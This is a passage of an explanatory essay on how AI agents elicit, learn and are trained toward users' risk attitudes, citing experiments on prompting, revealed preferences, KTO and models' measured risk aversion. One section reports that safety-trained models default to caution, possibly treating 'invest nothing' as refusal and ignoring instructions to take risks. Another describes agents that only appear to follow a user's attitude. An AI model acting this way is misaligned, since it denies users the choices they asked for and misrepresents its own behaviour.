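The agent should set a separate risk level for each domain, using the user's general answer only until it has asked about money, travel or health specifically. It should also repeat its questions from time to time, waiting months between them so that the user doesn't just repeat the answer she remembers. Averaging two answers would raise the reliability from 0.61 to 2 × 0.61 / (1 + 0.61), or about 0.76, if the errors are independent.

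The developer would still have to decide how much an agent should pay for safety at each level, perhaps based on what other travellers pay. The agent could then check which flight it would book at each of the three levels. If it would book the same flight at all three, it can go ahead, because having the traveller's level wrong wouldn't change the booking. Otherwise, it should show her the two fares and the chance of missing the wedding, and let her choose.

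## Can an agent learn a user's attitude and tell it from error?

An agent that asks about three broad levels of caution still has to consult its user whenever the levels lead to different bookings. It would interrupt her less if it could learn more about her attitude. But her choices and descriptions will contain mistakes, and the agent may learn those too.

### Three ways to learn

Clatterbuck and colleagues match three common ways of training or adjusting an AI with the information that each one needs from the user.

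| Method | What the user provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A record of real choices | It often leaves out the options she turned down |
| Prompting | A description in her own words | She may not know her attitude, or how to describe it |
| Preference modelling | Ratings or comparisons of options | It takes effort, and similar options are hard to compare |

An agent can imitate a user by copying what she did, or by trying to work out what she was aiming for and applying that to new situations. The second method, inverse reinforcement learning, would help if her usual flight were no longer offered and the agent had nothing to copy.

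A user can convey their risk attitude with a prompt as simple as "book me a table, and be careful". The agent may also infer it from hints, such as repeated questions about the worst case. However, language models tend to apply instructions too widely, so a request for caution about flights might also affect restaurant bookings.

Preference modelling fits a score that predicts the user's ratings. It suits people who can recognise a good option but couldn't describe one in advance.

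Clatterbuck and colleagues favour imitation and prompting because they distrust choices between hypothetical gambles. But a new user has no record to imitate, so her agent would have to start with her own description of her risk attitude.

### Stating or showing

An experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* compared people's choices with the instructions they wrote for an AI. Between February and April 2026, 296 people in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, while still able to see their earlier choices. Next, they decided whether they would rather give an AI the choices or the instructions. Finally, they made 13 new, similar choices.

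Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the new choices from different information. Its picks could determine a participant's bonus, so people had a reason to write useful instructions. The researchers excluded 23 people who pasted in text and six whose instructions were uninformative (one wrote "select A"), leaving 267 participants.

| Information the AI had | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
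| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The AI predicted a person's answers better from their choices than from instructions, but only by about 0.4 of a question out of 13. Even with all 13 choices, it predicted only about one more answer correctly than it did with no information about the person. Two choices worked as well as the instructions if they came from the harder questions or the Allais-type ones.

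People's difficulty in describing themselves seems to explain most of the gap. Claude's instructions did about as well as the choices, so the useful information can be put into words. The instructions people wrote averaged 239 characters and used words like "highest" and "chance", while Claude's averaged 1,546 and more often mentioned expected value.

The choices had no advantage over the instructions for people who showed no Allais-type reversals. Each reversal reduced the accuracy of the instructions by about 4 percentage points and of the choices by less than 3. This may be because someone who maximises expected utility only has to describe how she values money, while someone who weights probabilities also has to describe the weights.

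When the two methods differed in accuracy, 56% of people picked the more accurate one for themselves, which is not significantly better than chance. An agent could use both a user's instructions and her record, but it would then need a rule for conflicts. When the researchers gave an AI both, and the two pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Whether a user's instructions override her record may therefore depend on which company's model her agent runs on.

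A good description also helps only if the agent can apply it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) told four language models how much weight to give to missed illnesses, false alarms and deferred decisions in medical diagnosis. They then estimated the weights that best explained each model's decisions. All the models had trouble adopting the weights in the prompt. Claude succeeded with its own instructions, which shows that a model can follow a description of simple lottery preferences, but the medical results suggest that this may not hold for other kinds of decisions.

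The lottery experiment also scores predictions against what the person chose, even if the choice was a mistake. If someone writes "never pay extra for a long shot" and then pays extra for one, an AI that followed her instructions is marked wrong, though it may have done what she wanted.

### What people expect an AI to choose

A user could correct a badly matched agent if she noticed the mismatch. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) found that people are bad at anticipating what an AI would choose for them. In January 2025, 300 people made several economic choices and then predicted what a chatbot would choose for a human user in the same problems. They earned a bonus for predictions within 10% of GPT-4o's average answer.

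Two of the problems asked people how many tokens to bet. In the first, they had 100 tokens and a 35% chance of getting back three times their bet. In the second, they had 200 tokens and a 50% chance of getting back two and a half times their bet. Otherwise, they lost the tokens they bet.

| Problem | People's average bet | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 35% chance of triple | 32 | 36 | 12 |
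| 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times | 92 | 97 | 123 |

GPT-4o bet less than people in the first problem and more in the second, but people expected it to bet roughly as much as they did in both. A risk-neutral chooser would have bet everything each time, since each token bet returns an average of 1.05 tokens in the first problem and 1.25 in the second.

People also expected the AI to share their individual attitudes. Participants who bet 10 tokens more predicted that the AI would bet about 4 more, or about 5 more after correcting for careless answers. But the AI knew nothing about any of them, so its answer was the same for everybody. The error was similar in size among people who used AI more often.

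GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may be closer to the average person. Even so, people with different attitudes could still each expect the same AI to agree with them. He et al. show how this could lead users to delegate too much. In their model, an agent chooses what suits the average person, and a user's loss is the square of the distance between her ideal choice and the agent's. If she thinks the agent moves 44% of the way towards her ideal choice when it doesn't move at all, she expects a loss of 0.56², or about 31%, of the actual loss.

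A less biased agent can even make such a user worse off. For example, she might typically be off by 10 units when she guesses without studying a choice, while her agent is always off by 21. She notices only half of the agent's bias, so she expects it to be off by 10.5 and makes her own guess. If the developer then reduces the bias to 19, she expects the agent to be off by 9.5, delegates the choice, and ends up off by 19 instead of 10. A developer could prevent this by showing users sample choices before they delegate.

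### Ratings and prospect theory

Preference modelling is a standard way to train language models, but developers usually pool ratings from many people, which can hide differences in their attitudes to risk. Suppose half the raters prefer a safe itinerary to a middling one and the middling one to a risky one, while the other half have the opposite order. If each rater compares one pair, every pair splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Full rankings would reveal the two groups, because nobody would put the middling itinerary first. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the general result that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of raters.

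Some training methods build prospect theory into the objective itself, which might seem to give a model human attitudes to risk. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed the best-known one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It trains a model on answers that people have marked as good or bad, and gives each good answer this value:

v = λσ(β(r − z₀)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The formula has a reference point z₀, a loss-aversion setting λ and a risk-aversion setting β. But r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to write the answer than an earlier version of itself, not an amount of money. If the model is now twice as likely to write it, r is ln 2, or 0.69, whether the answer recommends a savings account or a lottery ticket.

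For bad answers, KTO reverses the sign inside σ and can use a different λ. Ethayarajh and colleagues set both values of λ to 1 by default, so the standard version has no loss aversion. They chose their recommended settings for their benchmark scores, and these usually gave good answers at least as much total weight as bad ones. The typical participant in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment weighted losses more than twice as heavily as gains.

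A "risk-neutral" version of KTO scored 6.1 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 52.6 for the standard version. This shows that the curve in KTO's formula matters for training, but not that a risk-neutral agent would make worse decisions for its user.

Ethayarajh and colleagues left out probability weighting because people don't see all the probabilities of a model's possible answers. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added it in *HUMANLINE*. They theorize that people overestimate how often a model produces extreme outputs and underestimate how often it produces typical ones. They assume that this distortion has the same shape as the one Tversky and Kahneman found for money, but acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

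Humanline limits how much each token (a word or part of one) can influence training. It divides the model's probability of writing the token by a reference version's probability, and keeps that ratio between 0.22 and 4.48. It also updates the reference version regularly during training. Liu and colleagues found that models trained this way on existing answers did as well as models trained on fresh ones. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference version, so the results are only weak evidence for the theory of perception.

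These probabilities are about what a model might write, whereas the user's risk attitude is about events such as a missed connection. Someone can overestimate how often a chatbot is brilliant and still be risk neutral about money. Liu and colleagues use one weighting setting for everyone and ask whether it should differ for each user. Even a personal setting would describe how the user perceives the model's outputs, not how much she would pay for a 10% chance of $1,000.

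Either method could still teach a model one user's attitude if she supplied the ratings. If she marked every long-shot purchase as good, KTO would make the model more likely to buy long shots, even with strong loss aversion in the formula.

### Separating utility from probability weights

To apply the user's risk attitude to new gambles, an agent has to estimate both her utility for money and her probability weights. A single answer, such as that a 70% chance of $1,000 is as good to her as a sure $500, isn't enough to separate the two.

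The trade-off method, which comes from Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe, solves this with a chain of questions in which the weights cancel out. It could begin with these two:

1. What amount X would make an even chance of X or nothing as good as an even chance of $900 or $400?
2. What amount Y would make an even chance of Y or nothing as good as an even chance of X or $400?

Let w be the weight the user gives to a 50% chance of the better prize. If she follows rank-dependent utility, her answers mean that:

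w[u(X) − u(900)] = (1 − w)[u(400) − u(0)]

w[u(Y) − u(X)] = (1 − w)[u(400) − u(0)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so u(Y) − u(X) = u(X) − u(900), whatever w is. The steps from $900 to X and from X to Y are equal in utility, and the agent can compare them in dollars.

| User | X | Y | Steps in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values each dollar equally, no weighting | $1,300 | $1,700 | 400, then 400 |
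| Values each dollar equally, typical weights | $1,451 | $2,002 | 551, then 551 |
| Utility is the square root of money, no weighting | $2,500 | $4,900 | 1,600, then 2,400 |

Equal steps show that the first two users value each extra dollar equally. The third needs a bigger second step because each extra dollar matters less to her as the prizes grow. Once the agent knows a user's utilities, it can find her weights with ordinary questions about what a gamble is worth to her. If the second user says that a 70% chance of $1,000 is worth $534 to her, her weight for 70% must be 0.534.

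The utility part of the method would still work even if Bernheim and Sprenger are right that people ignore rank, because both prizes would then get the same weight for their 50% chance, and that weight would still cancel.

Mistakes are a bigger problem, because each question builds on the last answer. If the first user carelessly says $1,400 instead of $1,300, her accurate answer to the second question is $1,800. Her steps are then $500 and $400, so each extra dollar appears to be worth more to her than the last. The choices would also have to be hypothetical, because the prizes are so large.

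### Inferring an attitude from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning could avoid the questions by working backwards from what the user does. The usual version assumes that people choose well but make random errors:

P(a) = e^(βV(a)) / Σ e^(βV(b))

Here P(a) is the chance of choosing option a, V is the value of an option, and the sum covers all available options. A larger β means fewer errors. The agent searches for the values that make the observed choices most likely. If V is always an average, the agent can explain caution only by changing what it thinks the user wants.

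Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning lets V depend on a risk attitude as well as the reward, and estimates both together. Consider a traveller who refuses connections with an 80% chance of success but accepts those with a 90% chance. If a successful cheap trip is worth 100 and a failed one 0, the usual method puts the value of the direct flight between 80 and 90. The risk-sensitive method can also fit her choices with a direct flight worth 70 and the typical weights.

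The explanations lead to different bookings when both flights are full and she has a 25% chance of a standby seat on either. Her overall chance of success on the cheap flight is then 20%. An agent with the first explanation values the direct flight at more than 80, so a 25% chance of it is worth more than the cheap flight's 0.20 × 100 = 20, and the agent chooses the direct flight. An agent with the second explanation weights the 25% chance as 0.291 and the 20% chance as 0.261. The direct flight is then worth 0.291 × 70 = 20.4 and the cheap one 0.261 × 100 = 26.1, so the agent chooses the cheap one.

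Her beliefs could also explain her choices. Perhaps she values the direct flight at 70, doesn't weight probabilities, and thinks an "80%" connection works only 65% of the time. Yamin and colleagues face the same ambiguity with language models, so they ask separately for the model's probabilities before estimating its priorities. An agent can likewise ask its user how likely she thinks the connection is to work.

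Adding a risk attitude to the model doesn't guarantee better predictions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* also tested a standard statistical model combining expected utility with random errors. It predicted 75% of the new choices, about the same as Claude. A version with cumulative prospect theory did similarly well, so its extra parameters added little accuracy when fitted to 13 choices.

### Value or error?

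Even an agent that had estimated the user's weights perfectly would not know whether to copy them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't settle this. They divide a person into a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. Her behaviour π is the result of both:

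p(R) = π

An agent that sees only π has to work out two unknowns from one equation. For any reward function at all, some planner produces the behaviour. Take the user who pays $150 for a 10% chance of $1,000 whenever someone offers one:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| As much money as possible on average | Overestimates what small chances are worth | Stop buying the tickets |
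| Long shots, as much as her weights imply | Without error | Keep buying them |
| The exact opposite of the row above | Always picks what she wants least | Stop buying them |
| Nothing | Buys them regardless | Anything |

All four rows predict the same purchases, and they would even if the agent watched every choice she ever made. The third row is one example of how reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged.

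Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help resolve this ambiguity. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for the last row needs little more than a list of what the user does. The third row is about as simple as the second, because it only adds two minus signs. A realistic account of her biases probably takes a longer program, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally.

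The agent therefore needs what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people want or what counts as choosing well, and the agent can't get them from observation. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people want more money rather than less, which rules out the last two rows. But choosing between the first two rows means taking a side in the dispute over probability weighting.

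Assuming that errors are random biases the agent, in a way that is easy to miss, toward reading repeated choices as the user's attitude. Suppose the agent initially assumes that the user wants as much money as possible on average, and sets β at 0.02 per dollar. Each ticket loses $50 on average, so the formula gives her only a 27% chance of buying one, and about a 1 in 500,000 chance of buying ten in a row. If she does buy ten, the agent will conclude that she likes long shots, because the formula doesn't allow for a mistake that people repeat.

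Other researchers have assumed particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, estimated people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This works only for biases the designer has thought of. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a newer approach as promising. It uses a flexible model of how people plan, which initially assumes nearly random errors and is then adjusted to fit systematic ones. This approach still starts from the assumption that people are roughly rational. Decision analysts' expected-utility standard is also a normative assumption, as is Makins's proposal to follow the attitude people want to have on reflection.

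The agent could also ask the user whether the tickets were a mistake. Her answer is itself behaviour to interpret, and it helps only if we assume that people usually recognise their mistakes and report them honestly. This is one of the easier assumptions to defend, and asking leaves the decision with her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that answers may depend on the wording, so the agent should ask more than once and in different ways.

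### How often to ask

Automated investment advisers have to decide how often to ask clients about risk. If they ask rarely, they miss real changes, such as a lost job. If they ask often and act on each answer, they react to passing moods and may sell a client's shares just after the market falls.

Averaging recent answers reduces the effect of moods but also delays the response to real changes. Suppose an adviser asks a client every month how much of her savings she wants in shares, and she normally says 60%. She might panic and say 20% for a single month, or lose her job and say 40% from then on.

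| Answers in the average | Just after the panic | Three months after losing her job |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 20% | 40% |
| Last 3 | 47% | 40% |
| Last 12 | 57% | 55% |

With twelve answers, the adviser barely reacts to the panic, but three months after she loses her job it still holds almost as many shares as before. With three, it has fully adjusted by then, but it would also have sold some of her shares during the panic.

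The adviser could do better by asking why her answer changed. If she has lost her job, it can act at once. If she mentions only the falling market, it could wait a month and ask again before selling. But waiting also depends on a judgement about whether her new answer is a mistake. She may have panicked, or she may have discovered how much she minds losing money.

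## What risk attitudes models have already, and whether others can be trained in

Before an agent has learned anything about its user, it chooses with a default attitude, the risk attitude a model shows when its instructions don't specify one. This attitude comes from the text the model learned from and the training that followed, and a developer has to measure it to know what it is.

### Reading a risk attitude from a model's scores

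In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster measured the risk attitudes of twelve models from six developers. The models chose between two portfolios and had to answer immediately with a single letter. In one example, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 10%, while portfolio B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%.

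Buchanan and Foster assume that a model values a portfolio like this:

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A model with a β of 0 chooses by expected return alone, and a higher β means more risk aversion. R is 125 for A and 544 for B, so B's expected return is 7 points higher and its R is 419 higher. A model should take A only if its β is above 7/419, or 0.0167. All twelve estimates are lower, so all twelve models should take B.

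If B's standard deviation were 35%, the cut-off would fall to 0.0056. Eight of the models should then take B and four should take A. The table shows two models from each group, with certainty equivalents calculated from the formula.

| Model | β | Sure return as good as A | Sure return as good as the riskier B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 5% | 8% | B |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 4% | 5% | B |
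| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 4% | 2% | A |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 4% | −3% | A |

Taken literally, Ministral's β means that it would choose a guaranteed 3% loss over a portfolio that gains 12% on average, which someone who asked it to invest their savings would probably want to know.

The estimates come from the scores that a language model gives to every possible next word. The difference between its scores for "A" and "B" determines how likely it is to give each answer, and Buchanan and Foster model that difference as:

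score of A − score of B = κ[(μ_A − μ_B) − β(R_A − R_B)]

They fit this equation to hundreds of menus. The effect of return on the scores is κ, which measures how strongly the model responds to differences in value. The effect of R is −κβ, so dividing it by −κ gives β. For closed models such as GPT-4o, whose scores aren't published, they asked each question 20 times and used the share of answers for each option instead.

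All twelve models were risk averse, with the highest β nearly four times the lowest.

### Order, extra options and wording

Qwen 3 (14B) has a β of 0.0033, and the equation implies it should choose the riskier portfolio, B, about 86% of the time. But it also tends to choose whichever portfolio comes first. If this bias were the average size that Buchanan and Foster estimated, the model would choose B 96% of the time when B came first and 61% when it came second.

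The order of the options mattered most when the choice was close. Among the seven models with public scores, order never determined the answer when one portfolio was better in both return and risk. It determined the answer in 14% of ordinary trade-offs and 42% of choices between portfolios that were about equally good.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. The average results correspond to a change in those odds of about 17% in Llama 3.1 (8B) and about fifteenfold in Gemma 4. The models usually still ranked the original two the same way, so this matters mainly for close choices. But an agent that shops online will see many inferior options, and a seller who understood the effect could add one on purpose.

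The layout of the question also affected β. Llama 3.1 (8B) had a β of 0.0091 with the standard wording but only 0.0002 when the same portfolios appeared as a compact list, which made it almost risk neutral. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, enough to change its choice in the table. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. These models therefore seem to have been risk averse on this task, but for some of them the size of β depends on the layout as well as the model.

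### Is the attitude the same in other tasks?

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tests of risk attitude, repeating each 100 times. In one test, a model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model would bet everything. Some models did so every time, while others bet little or nothing.

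Many of the 50 models were risk averse, but some were risk neutral or risk seeking. Their ranking stayed much the same when the stakes were 100 times larger. In a task about dividing money between shares and government bonds, the original ranking explained 95% of the variation in the new ranking. In two other tasks, it explained about half. This is good evidence of lasting differences between the models, though the ranking could also persist if some models tended to answer with high numbers whatever the stakes.

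Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, looked for consistent risk attitudes across very different tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden winds, judged how urgently patients needed care, and invested money. They also rated the danger in each situation from 0 to 100. These ratings let Sun and colleagues compare how boldly two models acted when they rated the danger equally, so that they didn't mistake underestimating a danger for boldness.

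Five of the models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Across all six models, the drone ranking correlates at only 0.33 with each of the others, and six models are far too few to distinguish that from chance. The drone task may also partly measure skill, since a model scores as bold if it keeps moving forward when it should be correcting for the wind.

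The models' attitudes also covered a much narrower range than people's, so very cautious or very bold users choosing among unmodified models would find few that suited them.

### Do models weight probabilities as people do?

A model trained on human writing might pick up human probability weighting. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested this by having 20 models and 360 people choose between the same pairs of gambles. Some versions of the gambles stated the odds, while others listed past outcomes, such as fifteen payments of $100 and five of $0.

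Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step, chose almost as a risk-neutral calculator would. The leading ones had a correlation of between 0.86 and 1 with such a calculator, compared with 0.14 for people. These models showed little sign of weighting probabilities as people do. Conversational models were further from risk neutrality and changed their choices more with order and wording, but no leading model of either kind had a correlation with people above 0.42.

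Most conversational models overweighted small probabilities when they saw lists of past outcomes. People who learn odds from experience usually underweight them, so even this distortion differs from the human one. However, Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to resemble those that make people depart from risk neutrality.

Loss aversion was also weak. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), estimates for nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means that losses and gains count equally. The usual human estimates are around 2. Most of the models chose a sure option over a gamble with the same average payoff, but that could be a way of breaking ties and doesn't show that they would give up much money for certainty.

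Mathematical training seems to explain much of the difference between the two kinds of model. Ge and colleagues compared open models with versions trained for mathematical reasoning, and the trained versions were consistently closer to risk neutral. Training a model to be better at mathematics may therefore also change how much risk it takes in other tasks, such as booking flights.

### Safety training and caution

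Training a model to behave well can make it more cautious. Ouyang and colleagues trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, such as refusing to explain how to make a bomb, and then repeated the risk tests. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models remained more cautious even when told to be risk-loving.

The effect was extreme in Mistral 7B, which had little prior safety training. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) found in *How Ethical Should AI Be?* that most of its answers were risk neutral before they trained it on all three qualities together, and 98% were risk averse afterwards.

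It isn't clear that these models learned an attitude to risk. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may treat "invest nothing" as another form of refusal, or choose whichever answer sounds most responsible. Either habit would make it a poor investor, but the two need different remedies. A developer could correct a habit of refusing by adding training examples in which the responsible answer is to take a good bet.

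### Prompts, examples and training

The easiest way to change a model's default risk attitude is to describe another one in a prompt. This works well on questionnaires. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) tested six small open models with a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. A version of Qwen 2.5 scored 23 by default, 45 when told to be aggressive and 16 when told to be cautious.

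Prompts change what a model says about risk more easily than how it chooses between gambles. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked two small models to act as 400 invented people. When asked about these people's attitudes, one model described 44% of the men but 4% of the women as risk-loving. It also invested more in shares when acting as a man. These differences largely followed stereotypes, but the model's choices between gambles and sure sums implied almost the same utility curve for men and women.

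Asking a model about its risk attitude is no more reliable. Yamin and colleagues found that four models had trouble describing the priorities that best explained their medical decisions. A developer should therefore test an agent's choices rather than rely on its self-description.

Wang and colleagues also tried showing models examples of the desired choices, but found no improvement with up to 40 examples. This may be a limitation of small models, since Claude Opus 4.5 predicted people's lottery choices somewhat better after seeing 13 examples.

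Training worked much better. Wang and colleagues used six target attitudes, from very cautious to risk seeking, and trained each model to prefer the choice the target would make. With the better of two training methods, the models made the target's choice in 85% to 98% of new problems. The target choices included some random variation, so even the target's own formula would have scored 94% to almost 100%. But all six targets used the true probabilities, so the experiment didn't show that training can give a model a user's probability weights.

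Buchanan and Foster came closer to setting an exact number. They trained Llama 3.1 (8B) towards a β of 0.0045 and, separately, towards a nearly risk-neutral 0.0001. For each menu, they adjusted the model until the difference between its scores matched the difference implied by the target β. On new menus, they measured a β of 0.00456 for the first model and 0.000087 for the second. The second is 13% too low, but that would change the value of the riskier portfolio B by less than 0.02 percentage points. Each model took at most three hours to train.

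They also trained the models to ignore order and irrelevant options, which almost eliminated the preference for one of two identical portfolios. But they tested different wordings only on the original models. A new layout was enough to make the original Llama almost risk neutral, so a developer would need to repeat those tests after training.

### From lotteries to other decisions

A risk attitude trained on lotteries is useful to a booking agent only if it carries over to bookings. It carries over to slightly different lotteries. When Wang and colleagues offered their trained models four options instead of two, the models made the target's choice 71% to 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

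The trained risk attitude carried over less well to areas of life other than money. On a questionnaire about five kinds of risk, the trained models' answers differed most on money and much less on health, recreation, ethics and social life. However, in the Gemma models that Dhoot and colleagues trained, caution with the model's own money spread somewhat to a user's money. Lottery training can therefore have too little effect on the decisions a developer cares about and an unwanted effect on other decisions.

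It can be reasonable for a risk attitude trained in one domain to carry over only partly to others, because people's own attitudes differ between money and health. But limited carry-over makes a good score on lotteries weak evidence about anything else. Fish and colleagues found that models' lottery choices failed to predict how risky their advice was. A developer who wants an agent to handle missed connections sensibly should train it on trips and test it on trips it hasn't seen. The tests should also list the flights in a different order and include some bad ones.

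### What the default means for each answer

An agent that is supposed to copy its user's risk attitude may only appear to do so. If she describes herself as adventurous, it might write enthusiastically about risky options but still choose the safest one. A simple check is to hide some of her past choices from the agent and see whether it makes the same ones. If it doesn't, the developer could train a few versions of the model with different risk attitudes and give her the one closest to her own, since training a separate model for every user would be expensive.

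A less obvious problem with correction is that the agent may add its own caution to the corrected numbers. The user described earlier wanted a 70% chance of $1,000 before she would give up a sure $500, and the correction lowered that threshold to 53%. An agent with a default attitude of r(p) = p² would raise it to about 73%, because 0.73² is about 0.53. The agent would then be more cautious than she was, even though the correction was meant to remove some of her caution.

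Developers who want to set a model's risk attitude themselves are in the best position to do so, because they can train the model directly. They also have to keep measuring it, because later training in safety or mathematics could change it. The same is true of Forethought's proposal to make AIs cautious about their own resources.

For the people who bear the risk, the most important question is whether the agent also applies the chosen attitude to physical danger. A regulator might require driving agents to be as cautious as the public wants, but it would have to test them in traffic, because an agent could make every lottery choice correctly and still drive too close to cyclists.
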